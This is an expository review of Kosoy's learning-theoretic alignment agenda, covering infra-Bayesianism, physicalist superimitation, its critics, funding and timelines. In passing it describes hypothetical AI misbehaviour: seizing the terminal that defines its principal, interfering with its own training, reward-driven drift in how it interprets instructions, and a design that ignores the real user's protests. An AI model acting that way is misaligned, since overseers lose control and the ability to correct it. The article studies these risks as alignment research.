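Kosoy thinks that many readers misunderstand the problem when they object that people don't have utility functions. Calling an AI aligned or safe is a value judgment, and such judgments make sense only in a model where people have more or less definite values. The model can be approximate. Astronomers can use the sun's center of mass without trouble, even though it has no precise location because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

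Astronomers can ignore the fuzziness of the sun's boundary because every reasonable way of drawing it puts the center in almost the same place. Nobody has shown that reasonable ways of inferring a person's utility function agree this closely, and an AI that optimizes very hard could turn small differences between the inferred functions into large differences in outcomes.

Other critics suggest that a person consists of several agents, or has preferences that change over time, as when someone plans to start saving next month and never does. Kosoy replies that researchers may have to extend the theory for such cases, but that the parts of a person, or the same person at different times, might cooperate well enough to behave like a single agent. She would study the simple model until it is well understood and abandon it only if it clearly fails.

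It is harder for her to say what kind of agent a person is. In 2023 she saw three possibilities.

- People are physicalists, and so is the AI. The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture then applies. But under the 2021 theory, people's considered values would have to obey the monotonicity principle.
- People are Cartesian, and the AI belongs to a new type that Kosoy calls transcartesian, whose hypotheses give the privileged place to the user instead of to the AI. She had only an early sketch of this theory.
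- People are Cartesian and the AI is a physicalist. The AI must then translate the user's values into physicalist ones. Under the 2021 theory, monotonicity would distort them, so the AI would not be fully aligned, though Kosoy thinks the difference may be small.

The later version of physicalism without monotonicity removes the main objection to the first option and the known defect of the third. But it does not show that people are physicalists, and the argument for epistemic alignment still depends on this.

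### Mistaken users and the lack of a second chance

The protocol can also misidentify the user. Kosoy warns that designers must set the ADAM threshold correctly and make sure that no other agent is present. She compares the danger to *The Fly*, in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect. If the threshold is too low, a pet or a program on the terminal may count as a second user. If it is too high, the person may not count as an agent. In both cases step 3 discards the hypothesis. If that hypothesis is the true one, the AI then plans only for universes that don't exist.

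An AI that accepted correction could recover from such a mistake, but Kosoy doesn't build on corrigibility. She finds the concept rather unnatural, and therefore hard to formalize and implement. Apart from weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle, she is relatively pessimistic about approaches that depend on it. Physicalist superimitation puts no limits on the AI's knowledge, methods or impact, which Kosoy counts as an advantage because the AI loses little capability. She also knows of no other protocol with a plausible account of robust inner alignment. The disadvantage is that safety depends entirely on the specification. If the AI identifies the wrong user, it isn't built to serve the real user's goals, even if the real user protests.

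*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* criticizes the idea of writing down the relationship between an AI and its principal, the person it should serve. It discusses Kosoy and Appel's approach under the name "computational superimitation". It mainly argues that nobody can specify a particular human with mathematical precision, and that shortcuts may not match what the designer meant. If the principal is defined as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the machine can seize the terminal and become its own principal. Defining the principal as an "agent" has the same problem, because people don't perfectly fit any mathematical object of manageable size. Even if a clean specification exists, unanticipated philosophical confusions could invalidate the reasons for trusting it.

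Kosoy's protocol addresses the terminal example by identifying the user from events at the start of the AI's life and using only the user's past, so seizing the terminal later changes nothing. It also doesn't need a formula for a particular person, only one for the relation between the person and the AI. But that relation is still a shortcut of the kind the post describes, and the threshold problem is one way it could fail to match the designer's intention.

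The post compares alignment with uploading, in which a machine scans a person and runs the scan with extra time to think. An upload would have much the same advantage over the original person that Kosoy wants her imitator to have. It would also keep the person's preferences without anyone having to define them, whereas superimitation has to extract a utility function first and can get it wrong. The post acknowledges that uploading technology is decades behind AI, so the AI would have to learn the person's preferences instead. The post predicts that this will be dangerous, because a system competent enough to learn them is also competent enough to interfere with its own training. Kosoy's approach would avoid this problem by fixing the objective before any learning starts, but that makes an error in the objective more serious.

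In the comments on *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a reader suggested that a language model could identify the principal from a plain-language description, which is far more compact than a formula. Someone replied that further reinforcement learning may shift the model's interpretation of the words toward whatever earns more reward.

The post says that very few people understand the assumptions behind superimitation well enough to question them. It expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment properly and build a superintelligence on that basis. Kosoy replied that she does hope to build one using this approach or a successor, but only after the theory is much more developed. She would first want to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, check them against other sciences and test them on small working models, using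 interpretability tools derived from the theory. Even then, she would go ahead only if an unaligned superintelligence were about to emerge elsewhere and its developers refused to pause. She would support a global moratorium that also applied to her own group, but without one she would not wait for an academic consensus.

All of this is far off, because the protocol so far describes what an AI should optimize but includes no algorithm for doing it. Taken literally, it requires searching every hypothesis about the universe for agents, using a measure that no program can compute. Kosoy points out that learning algorithms can approach Bayes-optimal behavior in small Markov decision processes without tracking every hypothesis, and she hopes something similar is possible here. She plans to solve the foundational problems first, then formalize a toy model under unrealistic assumptions, and relax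 those assumptions step by step. The last stage before practical engineering would be a model that people could conceivably implement if all work on AI capabilities stopped and they had a hundred years. In 2023 she described the proposal as still an informal idea, one stage before the first of these models.

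## How the program has been judged

Most judgments of Kosoy's program concern the theory behind her alignment proposal and how fast that theory is growing. The table lists the main steps so far.

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Kosoy first describes the agenda |
| August 2020 | Kosoy and Appel's first posts on infra-Bayesianism |
| November 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
| 2022 | PreDCA, the first version of the alignment proposal |
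| April 2023 | Kosoy's overview of the agenda |
| May 2024 | Kosoy's thesis on bandits and Gabor's post on haggling |
| April 2025 | Appel and Kosoy's general theory of regret bounds, and physicalism without monotonicity |
| 2026 | First simulation of an infra-Bayesian learner, conference publication of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, and an efficient learner for a special case of robust bandits |

Most of the exact dates come from *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the internet forum where Kosoy and Appel publish much of their work. Kosoy's thesis on regret bounds came almost four years after their first posts. Since then, the program has produced new theorems about learning every year.

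### People and money

Very few people worked on the program. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes progress as pretty good for the number of hours spent, and says that no obstacle so far has cast doubt on the whole enterprise. She also disagrees with Nate Soares, who had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a research program helps little. She thinks her list of open problems is long enough for many people to work on in parallel, and plans to put considerable effort into recruiting them.

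Several newcomers have contributed since. Scholars at MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, wrote the post on haggling, an article on running time in string machines, and an unpublished draft on compositional polytope-MDPs. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, offered a prize for work on the agenda. In late 2024, Kosoy still considered the number of competent researchers the bottleneck, and she sought people to mentor in February 2025 and January 2026.

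Kosoy posted a request for money to hire a third researcher on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The site lists the request as not funded, with $0 raised. In it, Kosoy says that her group spent about $400,000 in the preceding year. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. So the program has had serious backers, but it has not grown as Kosoy hoped. Nobody commented on the request, so it is unclear why donors did not fund it.

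### A critical review and what has happened since

The most detailed criticism in LessWrong's index is a "mostly critical review" by David Matolcsi from February 2023. Matolcsi, who had trained in pure mathematics, wrote it after studying the theory for three months under Kosoy's mentorship. He supported her continuing the work but advised new researchers to try the same problems in their own way before spending months on her formalism.

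His broadest complaint was that the theory had few results. Each post began with an important problem and continued with many formulas, so he had assumed that the formulas mostly solved it. He found definitions and conjectures instead, and very few good properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. He acknowledged that the problems were hard and that basically only two people had worked on them. Papers since 2024 answer much of this complaint by proving regret bounds for learners whose hypotheses describe the environment only partially. But these bounds cover only bandits and episodes that start afresh, and there is still no comparable theorem for an agent nearly as general as AIXI.

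Matolcsi also pointed out that infra-Bayesianism didn't address AIXI's uncomputable prior or its extremely slow learning. He didn't press this point, because he understood the aim to be a theory of an ideal agent. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner of 2026 is a first step, though it applies only to a narrow class of problems without states.

He considered traps the most serious flaw in AIXI as a model of a real agent, and infra-Bayesianism was not designed to deal with them. This criticism still holds, because the program has no guarantee that handles traps and nonrealizability together. The theorems on episodes and haggling exclude traps, and Kosoy's theorem about advisers allows them but covers only the realizable case. Kosoy hopes that metacognitive agents will help with traps, but in late 2024 she said an in-depth analysis of traps was still pending.

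Matolcsi thought the theory handled nonrealizability better than earlier approaches but couldn't tell how much better. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 work makes this clearer for bandits and episodic settings by showing which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn and which it can't. Matolcsi also found only preliminary results about games between infra-Bayesian agents. Gabor has since proved a guarantee for a single haggling agent, but cooperation between two such agents is still a conjecture.

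Matolcsi praised the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem, but a commenter on his review disagreed. The commenter argued that Nirvana is an artificial device, that the theorist could just as well cross out the cases it is meant to exclude, and that the theory therefore only returns the answer somebody put into it.

Kosoy replied that the theory does not need Nirvana, and that the commenter had missed the main point, which is learning. Gelb's theorem on repeated pseudocausal problems, published in December 2025, supports this reply and partly answers the commenter, because an agent can adopt the hypothesis that Omega predicts correctly and keep it only if experience supports it. But no experiment has yet shown an agent learning this.

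The commenter also expected a good learner to solve the version of transparent Newcomb that is not pseudocausal. Kosoy suspects that this is impossible, because to learn, an agent has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. The agent then has no reason to follow the policy that hypothesis recommends for the supposedly impossible situation.

She later corrected herself, saying that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for physicalist agents. They would one-box in a repeated version of transparent Newcomb, but they may fail in other problems. Suppose an agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An agent that follows updateless decision theory one-boxes. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard a version of itself that pressed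 B as "not really me", and therefore as unpredictable, so it may take both boxes.

Matolcsi found the questions behind physicalism especially interesting, but he called the theory "a failed framework" because its monotonicity principle prevents an agent from counting suffering as bad. He argued that such an agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream. The best defense he had heard was that the universe is probably finite, so any space used for a hell is no longer available for a heaven. He wasn't convinced, because once the agent had created all the ordinary pleasures, it might want to add the joy of rescuing someone from a torture chamber, and it wouldn't count the torture as bad.

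The version of physicalism that Marcus Ogren described in 2025 drops the monotonicity principle. This answers the objection but loses some consistency between coarse and detailed beliefs. Matolcsi's other objections to physicalism still apply. He disliked its assumption that only computations matter, partly because it makes their timing irrelevant, so the agent could simulate the moments of a person's life a thousand years apart, and even out of order. He also pointed out that a physicalist hypothesis is longer than the laws of physics, because it includes beliefs about what programs output. Kosoy replies that any agent needs such beliefs.

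New theorems are unlikely to settle Matolcsi's disagreement with the alignment proposal. He doesn't want an AI to infer people's values and maximize them, and prefers one that accepts correction. If an AI discovered that random fluctuations will produce conscious minds long after the stars have died, and concluded that this matters morally, he would want it to report the discovery and let people decide what to do. In their discussions, Kosoy said that the mathematics should help people understand such questions far better before anyone builds an AI that maximizes inferred values. Matolcsi doubts that people will ever understand all of these questions well enough for him to trust such an AI.

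### Who can check the theory

Matolcsi also reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the 2020 posts. adamShimi had called them "really dense" two years earlier, in a long post meant to make them easier to follow. He thought Kosoy and Appel were good at explaining the intuition behind each idea, and blamed the difficulty mainly on the theory's complexity.

LessWrong readers seem to have wanted explanations more than proofs. The five posts with proofs for the 2020 sequence have a combined estimated reading time of about two and a half hours and no comments. The post that defines a-measures and infradistributions has 41 points from readers' votes, while a job advertisement for someone to help explain the theory has 130 and a series of videos for beginners has 140. There is little public sign that anyone has checked the proofs, though someone may have done so without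 commenting.

In March 2023 the researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of the theory in terms of game theory. In a related discussion, one reader distinguished external results, which answer questions people might ask without having heard of infra-Bayesianism, from internal ones. The reader classed the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the theorems about physicalism as internal. The later regret bounds do better by this standard, because many researchers outside the program already study bandits and games.

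Kosoy and Appel have since added a note to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first of the 2020 posts, saying that they no longer recommend the sequence to beginners. The sequence uses obsolete notation, but some of its results appear nowhere else. They now recommend Gelb's series, which opens with *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Gelb begins with the failures of an ordinary Bayesian agent, explains standard reinforcement learning, and then introduces credal sets. She leaves the more general fuzzy sets until the last post and puts the proofs in separate posts.

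Some readers have compared the theory with mathematics published elsewhere. *Kosoy's infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)*, for example, notes that a version of infra-Bayesian belief is almost the same as a construction by Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli. It also disputes an interpretation in which two extra elements of the theory represent a game ending with a reward for either the agent or the adversary.

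The work on learning has received the most outside scrutiny. *Ambiguous Online Learning* passed peer review, and Aryal and colleagues turned the basic definitions into a working program. Physicalism has received much less scrutiny. The post on its non-monotonic version had no comments in the forum's index, although Kosoy considered monotonicity by far the biggest problem with the framework. The post's author, Ogren, is Kosoy's spouse and credits her with the mathematics, so the post isn't an independent check.

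### Ideal agents and trained networks

A more basic question is whether a correct theory of ideal agents would help much in understanding real AI systems. Matolcsi used chess to explain why it might. It is very hard to predict how the chess program AlphaZero will play by examining its artificial neurons. But we can prove that minimax, an ideal method that considers every possible continuation, never loses to a simple trap like scholar's mate. A strong program approximates minimax, so it probably won't lose to the trap either.

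Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AIs would be close enough to an ideal agent for such reasoning to work. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. But knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would not have helped British generals predict his movements, or helped a schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. Matolcsi expected the first transformative AI to be, like Napoleon, a collection of rough heuristics, only stranger.

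The analogy is unfair to theory in one respect. A schoolteacher can't choose how a child's brain learns, whereas AI developers choose the training method and the objective. A theory of how these choices affect behavior could be useful even if the trained system is far from ideal. But this would require results connecting the theory of agents to trained networks, which Kosoy's program doesn't have yet.

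Kosoy answers doubts about the program's relevance mainly by arguing that without theory, nobody can know whether experimental results will hold for new systems. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she adds that a theory improves people's intuitions even if they never calculate anything with it. For example, someone who understands heat, work and entropy will reason better about engines.

One of Kosoy's own ideas suggests a limit to what the theory can explain about current systems. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she describes how an AI that learns by imitation could come close to human intelligence while still lacking important parts of it. With enough computing power, the AI's hypotheses could include an accurate model of a human mind, although the world as a whole would still be far too complicated to model accurately. By imitating people, the AI would acquire their ability to cope with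 nonrealizable situations without a method of its own. A theory of how agents learn in such situations might then explain little about how this AI was trained.

In an online exchange in 2025, another researcher predicted that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would be a change to the models' training that made them more cautious in unfamiliar situations. The researcher expected few of the theorems to carry over and doubted that results for environments without traps would help anyone build a safe agent.

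Kosoy answered that she doesn't usually consider safer language-model agents a viable route to aligned AI, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches are promising. She declined to discuss practical adaptations of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought the information could be dangerous. The other researcher accepted this but said it meant the conversation couldn't make real progress. Outsiders can therefore judge the program's relevance only from the published theory.

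The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has included some of Kosoy's problems in its call for research, *Learning Theory*. AISI asks for something close to her frugal universal prior, so that proofs about alignment can apply to systems that run on real hardware. It suggests string machines and compositional polytope-MDPs as examples, citing Kosoy. It also asks for a performance bound for agents that can run computations internally, much like her metacognitive agents.

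These are two items on a long list. Most of the others are questions about trained networks, such as why certain batch sizes work well or when a model is likely to become deceptive. AISI evidently considers Kosoy's problems worth solving, but the list doesn't support her view that a theory of agents has to come first.

LessWrong users also disagreed about the agenda when they reviewed the best posts of 2023. One reviewer thought Kosoy's overview made a strong case for mathematical theory and called the agenda underrated. Another found it "aesthetically nice" but thought that agendas based on automating research would do more to reduce existential risk. A third called it very promising and wanted to see it combined with other approaches, such as methods for supervising AIs on tasks that people can't easily judge.

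### Whether there is time

In 2023 Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that her agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether it would arrive in time. In the 2025 exchange, she said that no method was likely to make much difference to the risk within two years, but that there were probably more than 15 years left. Her plan depends heavily on that estimate, because it calls for solving the foundational problems before designing a practical system.

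The idea about imitation suggests one way researchers could gain time. AIs that learned by imitation might automate much of human work and then stop improving for a while because they lacked the methods to go further. Kosoy describes this as a possibility and notes that AI researchers might help find the missing methods, which would end the pause.

AI systems have begun to speed up Kosoy's program. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound. One of the 2023 reviewers asked who was thinking about what "armies" of automated alignment researchers should do, and suggested that they might work on the problems Kosoy describes. This would reduce the shortage of researchers that she has complained about for years.

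But the setting and the measure of success were already fixed when Astra improved the bound. Other parts of the program still need someone to judge whether a definition is right, for example whether the bridge transform captures what it means for the universe to run a program, or whether ADAM can distinguish a person's values from their mistakes. A proof alone can't settle these questions, and producing theorems faster would give the few people who understand the theory more to check.
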